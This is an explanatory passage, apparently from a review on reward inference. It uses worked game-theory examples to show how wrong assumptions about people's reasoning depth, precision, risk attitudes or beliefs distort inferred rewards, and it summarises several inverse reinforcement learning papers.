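Suppose that Row players' true reward θ for the outcome of T and L is 3, and that half of them are at level 1 of quantal level-k and half are at level 2. Level-1 players pick T with probability 0.62 and level-2 players with probability 0.92, so 77% of all Row players pick T. An analyst who assumes that everyone is at level 1 thinks that players expect L only half of the time, and so needs a θ of 4.41 to explain why so many pick T. An analyst who assumes that everyone is at level 2 estimates θ at 1.64, which wrongly implies that Row players prefer the outcome of B and R, worth 2, to that of T and L.

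Poisson-QCH does worse than either of these models here. With τ = 1.12, it puts a third of the players at level 0, so the rest would have to value T very highly to bring the total choosing T up to 77%. The resulting estimate of θ is about 5.4. Poisson-QCH has a good record of predicting play, but it can still distort the recovered rewards when the population contains no level-0 players.

All of these models fit the original game exactly, so more data from that game would not reveal the error. It shows up in the swapped game, where Column gets 1 for L and 3 for R. Row's payoffs are unchanged, and 41% of Row players now pick T.

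| Assumed model | θ from original game | Predicted share of T in swapped game | θ from swapped game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half level 1, half level 2 (true) | 3.0 | 41% | 3.0 |
| All level 1 | 4.4 | 77% | 1.3 |
| All level 2 | 1.6 | 17% | 11.7 |
| Poisson-QCH | 5.4 | 64% | 1.6 |

With 100 players in the swapped game, the sampling error in the share of T is about five percentage points, so each wrong model clearly fails. Estimating θ separately in each game also shows that a model is wrong, because a payoff that is the same in both games should not appear to change.

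### Wrong precision

Suppose now that all Row players are at level 1 and that λ is really 0.5, but the analyst assumes 1. The log-odds of T are 0.5 × (1.5 − 1) = 0.25, and the analyst's θ solves θ/2 − 1 = 0.25, which gives 2.5. For level-1 players in general, the estimate is

2 + (true λ / assumed λ)·(θ − 2).

Overstating λ pulls the estimate towards 2, the value at which a level-1 player is indifferent, and understating λ pushes it away from 2. In both cases, the analyst still identifies the preferred action correctly.

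The error is larger at level 2, because a shared λ also determines what Row expects Column to do. If λ is really 0.5, a level-2 Row player expects L with probability 0.73, but the analyst thinks it is 0.88. The estimate of θ falls to 1.2, which again reverses Row's ranking of the two outcomes.

Changing a known payoff reveals the problem. If the combination of B and R pays 4 instead of 2, the same analyst, studying level-1 players, infers a θ of 3.5 rather than the 2.5 inferred from the first game. This check assumes that λ is the same in both games. Zhu and colleagues' evidence suggests that precision falls as games become more complex, so a λ measured in easy games will be too high for hard ones. Measuring λ within each game is safer, for example with the private bonus for picking T that raises the log-odds by exactly λ.

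### Attitudes to risk and to other people

Let θ be the cash value of a prize that Row receives if the players pick T and L. Row considers the prize worth 3 in cash, but each extra unit of money matters less to Row than the last. Suppose Row's utility for an amount x is 2√(x/2), so that 2 in cash has a utility of 2 and the prize has a utility of 2.45. An analyst who correctly assumes that Row is at level 1, but wrongly assumes that utility is proportional to money, infers that θ is 2.45 instead of 3.

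Raising the stakes reveals the error, because the analyst's estimate for the same prize changes. If the outcome B and R pays 8 in cash, its utility is only 4, and the analyst infers that the prize is worth 6.45. To correct this, the analyst would need to estimate the curvature of utility along with θ, which requires several known payoffs of different sizes.

Concern for others is also easy to mistake for a player's own reward. In the coordination version where Column gets 3 for T and L and 2 for B and R, suppose that Row adds half of Column's payoff to her own, so that the outcomes are worth 4.5 and 3 to her. At level 1, the log-odds of T are 0.75, and an analyst who assumes that Row is selfish gets a θ of 3.5. This estimate still predicts Row's choices in the same game, but it is wrong to expect her valuation to stay the same if Column's payoffs change.

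Higher-level players also react to Column's payoffs for strategic reasons, so a reaction alone does not prove that Row cares about Column. An experimenter can separate strategy from concern by letting a random device with announced odds choose Column's action, while a real person still receives Column's payoff. The announced odds fix Row's beliefs about that action, so if changing the person's payoff still changes Row's choices, the cause must be concern for the other person or a rule such as fairness.

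### Levels that change during play

People may reason at a higher level as they gain experience. Suppose that one person plays the example game 100 times, at level 1 for the first 50 rounds and at level 2 for the rest, and picks T 77 times. An analyst who assumes a constant level, and considers levels 1 and 2 equally likely, finds two equally good estimates of the payoff, 4.4 and 1.6. At the true value of 3, the likelihood is less than 1% of its peak, because neither level is likely to produce 77 T's at that payoff.

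The formula for anonymous choices, which treats the level as newly drawn in each round, gives the right answer here if the analyst knows that the two levels are equally common.

The person picks T about 62% of the time in the first half of the rounds and 92% in the second, so an analyst who assumes level 1 throughout gets reward estimates of 3.0 and 6.8. The difference could come from a change in the person's beliefs or in their preferences. Reported beliefs would help to tell these explanations apart, since a rise from 50% to 88% in the expected chance of L would account for the whole difference.

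### Players who misjudge each other's goals

An analyst who knows the players' levels can still be wrong about what the players know. Suppose that level-2 Row players mistakenly think that L is worth only 0.5 more than R to Column, when the true difference is 2. They expect Column to play L with probability 0.62. An analyst who assumes that they know Column's true payoffs infers a θ of 1.5.

Khan and colleagues study errors of this kind by comparing their "level-2" inference with "level-1" inference, which assumes that the players know each other's goals. "Level" again refers to beliefs about goals, not steps of reasoning.

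Khan and colleagues first simulated two-player games lasting three steps, with costs that rise with the square of each player's deviations. As the players' beliefs about each other diverged, level-1 inference fitted the behaviour less well, while level-2 inference could accommodate the larger differences. They also derived a lower bound on the fitting error of level-1 inference, which depends on how much the games the players believe they are playing differ. These results concern the fit to behaviour, so they do not directly measure the error in the inferred goals.

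Khan and colleagues simulated two cars heading for the centre of the same lane, one metre from the edge of a four-metre road. They ran the simulation 64 times with different beliefs about the other car's target. Accurate beliefs led to a smooth lane change, while large errors often led to deadlock. With intermediate errors, the cars sometimes got stuck at first but then recovered.

In one such run, both methods wrongly estimated during the deadlock that the cars were aiming for the middle of the road. Level-2 inference also estimated that each driver believed the other was aiming there, which explained the deadlock but was wrong. Once the second car began to change lanes, level-2 inference quickly found that driver's actual mistaken belief. It never fully recovered the first driver's belief, because that belief no longer affected anyone's driving after the cars had separated.

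Both methods eventually found the correct target lanes, so in this run ignoring mistaken beliefs distorted the inferred goals only temporarily. However, an analyst whose recording stopped during the deadlock would have inferred the wrong goals. The method re-estimates its parameters from a moving window of 1.5 seconds and assumes that they are constant within it. An analyst could treat changing levels of reasoning in the same way, but would have fewer observed choices for each estimate.

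### Can behaviour alone reveal the right model?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that without further assumptions an analyst cannot avoid these errors by estimating the behaviour model and the rewards together, however much data is available. They call whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour a planner. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, such as one that ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour. The behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

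The usual remedy for having too many explanations is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Any planner and reward function that explain the behaviour can be used to generate it, so no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. A few extra lines of code turn a description of the behaviour into an absurd explanation. For example, the person wants nothing and simply acts this way, or the person gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what they do.
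3. These absurd explanations are therefore among the simplest available.
4. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also costs very little. A person who pursues a goal competently and a person who pursues the opposite goal with perfect incompetence behave identically.

They also argue that the explanation we would consider reasonable is much more complex, because it has to include the details of human biases. They support this conjecture with examples, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate or wine. The rest of the argument requires a programming language in which the operations in steps 2 and 4 are short, as they are in ordinary languages.

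The same kind of reversal can occur in the example game. If Row is at level 1, T has a probability of 73% when θ = 4 and λ = 1. It has the same probability when θ = 0 and λ = −1, which describes someone who tends to choose what they like less. Raising the known payoff of B and R from 2 to 3 separates the two explanations, because the probability of T falls to 62% under the first and rises to 82% under the second. But this test works only if Row prefers 3 to 2. If the known payoffs might also be reversed, Row's choices can't distinguish the two explanations.

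Armstrong and Mindermann call such background assumptions normative. Quantal level-k and quantal cognitive hierarchy models make several, including that λ is positive and that people in experiments want more money. These assumptions are reasonable, and analysts can still use them, but the impossibility result means that a good fit cannot justify them.

One can still learn part of the behaviour model from data when some of it is fixed in advance. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, report that Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations in similar tasks and concluded that this was difficult without prior knowledge of the biases.

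### How much damage a small error can do

If no behaviour model is exactly right, it matters whether a nearly correct one gives nearly correct rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024) raise this question in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* after reviewing efforts to build more realistic models, such as ones that allow for risk aversion or impatience about the near future. Their answers concern one person making decisions over many steps.

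Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors a logit model is robust to. If a person's most likely action in each state is optimal and every action has some chance of being chosen, the inferred rewards have the same optimal behaviour as the true ones, however else the choice probabilities depart from the logit formula. The logit model recovers the person's full ranking of all possible ways of behaving only if its single error is in the precision. A model that assumes perfect optimality is not robust to any errors.

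Reward inference can tolerate a wrong λ in a single-agent problem, where the environment doesn't depend on the person's precision. That tolerance does not carry over to the level-2 players above, because their beliefs also depend on λ.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no test with a distance between reward functions. The distance is 0 if two reward functions rank all ways of behaving in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite order. If the analyst is even slightly wrong about how actions change the state or about the discount factor, the distance between the recovered and true reward functions is not guaranteed to be below 0.5.

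A player at a fixed level treats the opponent as part of the environment, so a wrong assumption about depth is an error of this kind. Suppose the analyst thinks Row expects L half of the time. Then T has an expected payoff of 1.5 whether it pays 3 against L and 0 against R, or 13 against L and −10 against R. If Row really expects L 88% of the time, T is worth 2.6 in the first case and 10.3 in the second. An analyst who does not know what T pays against R could infer either pair of payoffs, or a more extreme one. In the example game that payoff is known to be 0, which limits the errors in θ.

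Assuming the wrong discount factor similarly distorts the recovered rewards, because the state-by-state additions to rewards described earlier cancel out only for the discount factor used to construct them.

Skalse and Abate also proved that no model in which behaviour changes continuously with rewards can guarantee accurate recovered rewards when behaviour differs slightly from the model's predictions. The example game suggests why. If Row is at level 1, a θ of 2.02 gives T a probability of 50.25% and a θ of 1.98 gives 49.75%, so a change of half a percentage point reverses the preferred action. Someone with these payoffs would lose almost nothing by taking the less preferred action. But the distance that Skalse and Abate use does not depend on the overall size of the payoffs, and it counts such a reversal as a complete failure.

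These theorems describe the worst case over very large sets of reward functions. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards could remove some of the negative results, though the true reward function would then have to be in the restricted set.

### A more hopeful bound

Hong and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion, although they begin with a negative result. If actions are continuous, then for any data set there is a possible human who differs very little from the assumed model but whose true rewards are far from the estimate. They construct this human by changing the model's choice probabilities at exactly the actions in the data, and real people are unlikely to differ from the model in this way.

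Their positive result requires the log-likelihood to be curved downwards by at least some amount c everywhere. The average squared error in the reward parameters is then at most

(2/c) × the average divergence between actual behaviour and the model's prediction at the true rewards.

The divergence is the Kullback-Leibler kind. If the condition holds, halving the divergence halves the bound on the squared error.

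The same reasoning works in the example game when an analyst wrongly assumes that everyone is at level 1. The model predicts 62% at θ = 3, while the actual share is 77%, a divergence of 0.050. If θ is known to be between 0 and 5, c is about 0.037 and the error is at most 1.6, compared with an actual error of 1.4. If θ could be as high as 10, c would be much smaller, because level-1 players would then pick T almost every time, and the bound would rise to 4.7.

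Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward function, though there is rarely only one, and leave open how often the curvature condition holds. The condition can fail when levels are hidden, for example, because the likelihood can then have two separate peaks.

Hong and colleagues tested their conclusion in simulations and on ten people playing Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing computer game. The unknown reward parameter was the landing pad's position. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate the players, then changed the assumed model step by step from near-perfect play towards the imitation. The error in the estimated position fell without sudden jumps as the model improved.

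This is encouraging, but each step moved the model directly towards the right answer. Researchers who improve a behaviour model don't know the right answer in advance, so they may fix one error and leave another that the first had been cancelling out.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness, over-optimism and loss aversion, and inferred their rewards in small decision problems with 64 possible reward functions. Treating a biased person as merely noisy sometimes gave worse results than keeping the initial guess. Allowing for the right type of bias helped even when its assumed strength was wrong. By analogy, an analyst of games may gain more from including levels of reasoning at all than from estimating the exact share of people at each level, though Chan and colleagues did not test models of strategic reasoning.

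### Is it safer to assume too little reasoning?

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) found a case where one mistake about the person's depth of reasoning is always at least as bad as the other. A person shows a robot what they want, and both benefit if the robot understands. A literal person simply acts on their preferences, and a literal robot assumes the person is doing this. A pedagogic person acts so as to teach a literal robot, and a pedagogic robot assumes the person is pedagogic.

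For example, a robot may not know whether walking on the grass is allowed. A pedagogic person who knows that it is allowed will walk on the grass to show the robot. A robot that assumes people are pedagogic will therefore conclude that the grass is forbidden when it sees someone on the pavement. It will be wrong if the person was literal and just happened to take the pavement.

Let H₀ and R₀ be the literal person and robot, H₁ and R₁ the pedagogic ones, and U their shared payoff. Milli and Dragan prove that

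U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The outer inequalities hold because each robot responds optimally to the kind of person it assumes. The middle one holds because a pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does. A robot that wrongly assumes the person is literal therefore does at least as well as one that wrongly assumes the person is pedagogic. The proof works for any two neighbouring levels of this kind.

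The result was tested on data from 60 people who moved around a grid where they lost points for stepping on tiles of certain colours. Some participants knew that a learner would watch them and were asked to teach it. For both groups, the literal model identified the penalised colours more accurately than the pedagogic model, although the difference was not statistically significant for the teaching group. The literal model was the better fit for about 30% of the teaching group, which explains only part of the pedagogic model's poor performance.

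Analysts of games cannot rely on the same rule, because Row has no interest in helping the analyst and may not share Column's payoffs. In the example game, treating level-2 players as level 1 gives a θ of 6.8, while treating level-1 players as level 2 gives 0.84. Assuming too little depth produces the larger absolute error (3.8 against 2.2), but assuming too much produces the larger error as a ratio, so neither mistake is safer in general.

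### Why better prediction can give worse rewards

Milli and Dragan also constructed a small example in which the model that predicts behaviour better is worse at identifying goals. The example has two equally likely goals and three possible behaviours.

| | Behaviour 1 | Behaviour 2 | Behaviour 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, goal 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model A, goal 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model B, goal 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
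| Model B, goal 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

In nine observations, people with goal 1 choose behaviour 1 twice and behaviour 2 once, and people with goal 2 choose behaviour 2 twice and behaviour 3 four times. Model A gives these observations four times the probability that model B does, because it gives behaviour 3 a higher probability. But under either model, behaviour 3 shows that a person has goal 2, so predicting it better doesn't help to identify anyone's goal.

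Only behaviour 2 is ambiguous. Model A treats it as uninformative, while model B correctly takes it as a sign of goal 2. The probability of getting all the goals right is (1/2)³ = 0.125 under model A and (1/3)(2/3)² = 0.148 under model B. (The paper prints the last exponent as 3, but its data give 2.)

Assuming the wrong level can also fit the choices better yet give a larger error in θ. In the population that is half level 1 and half level 2, at the true θ of 3, assuming that everyone is at level 1 makes 100 typical choices about 160 times as probable as assuming that everyone is at level 2. But when θ is unknown, the level-1 assumption gives the larger error in θ, 1.41 against 1.36. The error in θ is the error in log-odds divided by the product of λ and the probability that Row gives to L. Level-1 players give L a probability of only 0.50, so a smaller error in log-odds becomes a larger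 error in θ.

How much this matters depends on what the rewards are for. If the aim is to imitate people in familiar situations, a wrong reward function that reproduces their behaviour may be good enough. But economists usually want to predict the effects of a change. Rawat and Rust give the example of Danish car taxes, which had varied so little that researchers could not learn from past changes what a tax cut would do. The researchers instead estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and used them to simulate alternatives. An error in those preferences could have changed the predictions without affecting the fit to existing behaviour.

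### Checks that can reveal the error

To test a behaviour model on held-out data, the analyst needs to hold out whole games in which beliefs, stakes or the other player's payoffs differ but the unknown reward stays the same. Holding out a fifth of the choices from the example game would not separate the models in the first table of this section, because they all predict the same 77%. If a model fails on a held-out game, it is wrong somewhere, but several different errors can produce the same failure. Changing one feature at a time makes the cause easier to find.

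An analyst can test the recovered reward directly in games with known payoffs by hiding a payoff and trying to recover it, as Noti did for equilibrium models. The test should ideally use the same people and games of similar difficulty, because precision may differ with other people or difficulty levels. Outside the laboratory, the true payoffs are often unknown. Asking people what they want is an imperfect substitute because interpreting their answers requires assumptions about which biases affect them, as Chan and colleagues point out.

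When fitted to the original game alone, the wrong behaviour models gave values of θ from 1.6 to 5.4. The range narrows sharply if the models must also fit the swapped game. For example, an analyst might replace quantal level-k beliefs with cognitive hierarchy beliefs, so that level-2 players expect L 70% of the time in the original game and 30% in the swapped one. A population with 18% of players at level 1 and the rest at level 2 then fits both games with a θ of 2.9, which is close to the true payoff even though the beliefs and level shares are wrong.

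Agreement between models is reassuring only about the assumptions on which they differ. Both of these models assume selfish players with a λ of 1, so they would agree even if that assumption were wrong. To measure the effect of a wrong assumption, the analyst can simulate choices by players who are less precise or who care about others, fit the original model to those choices, and compare the estimated θ with the one used in the simulation.
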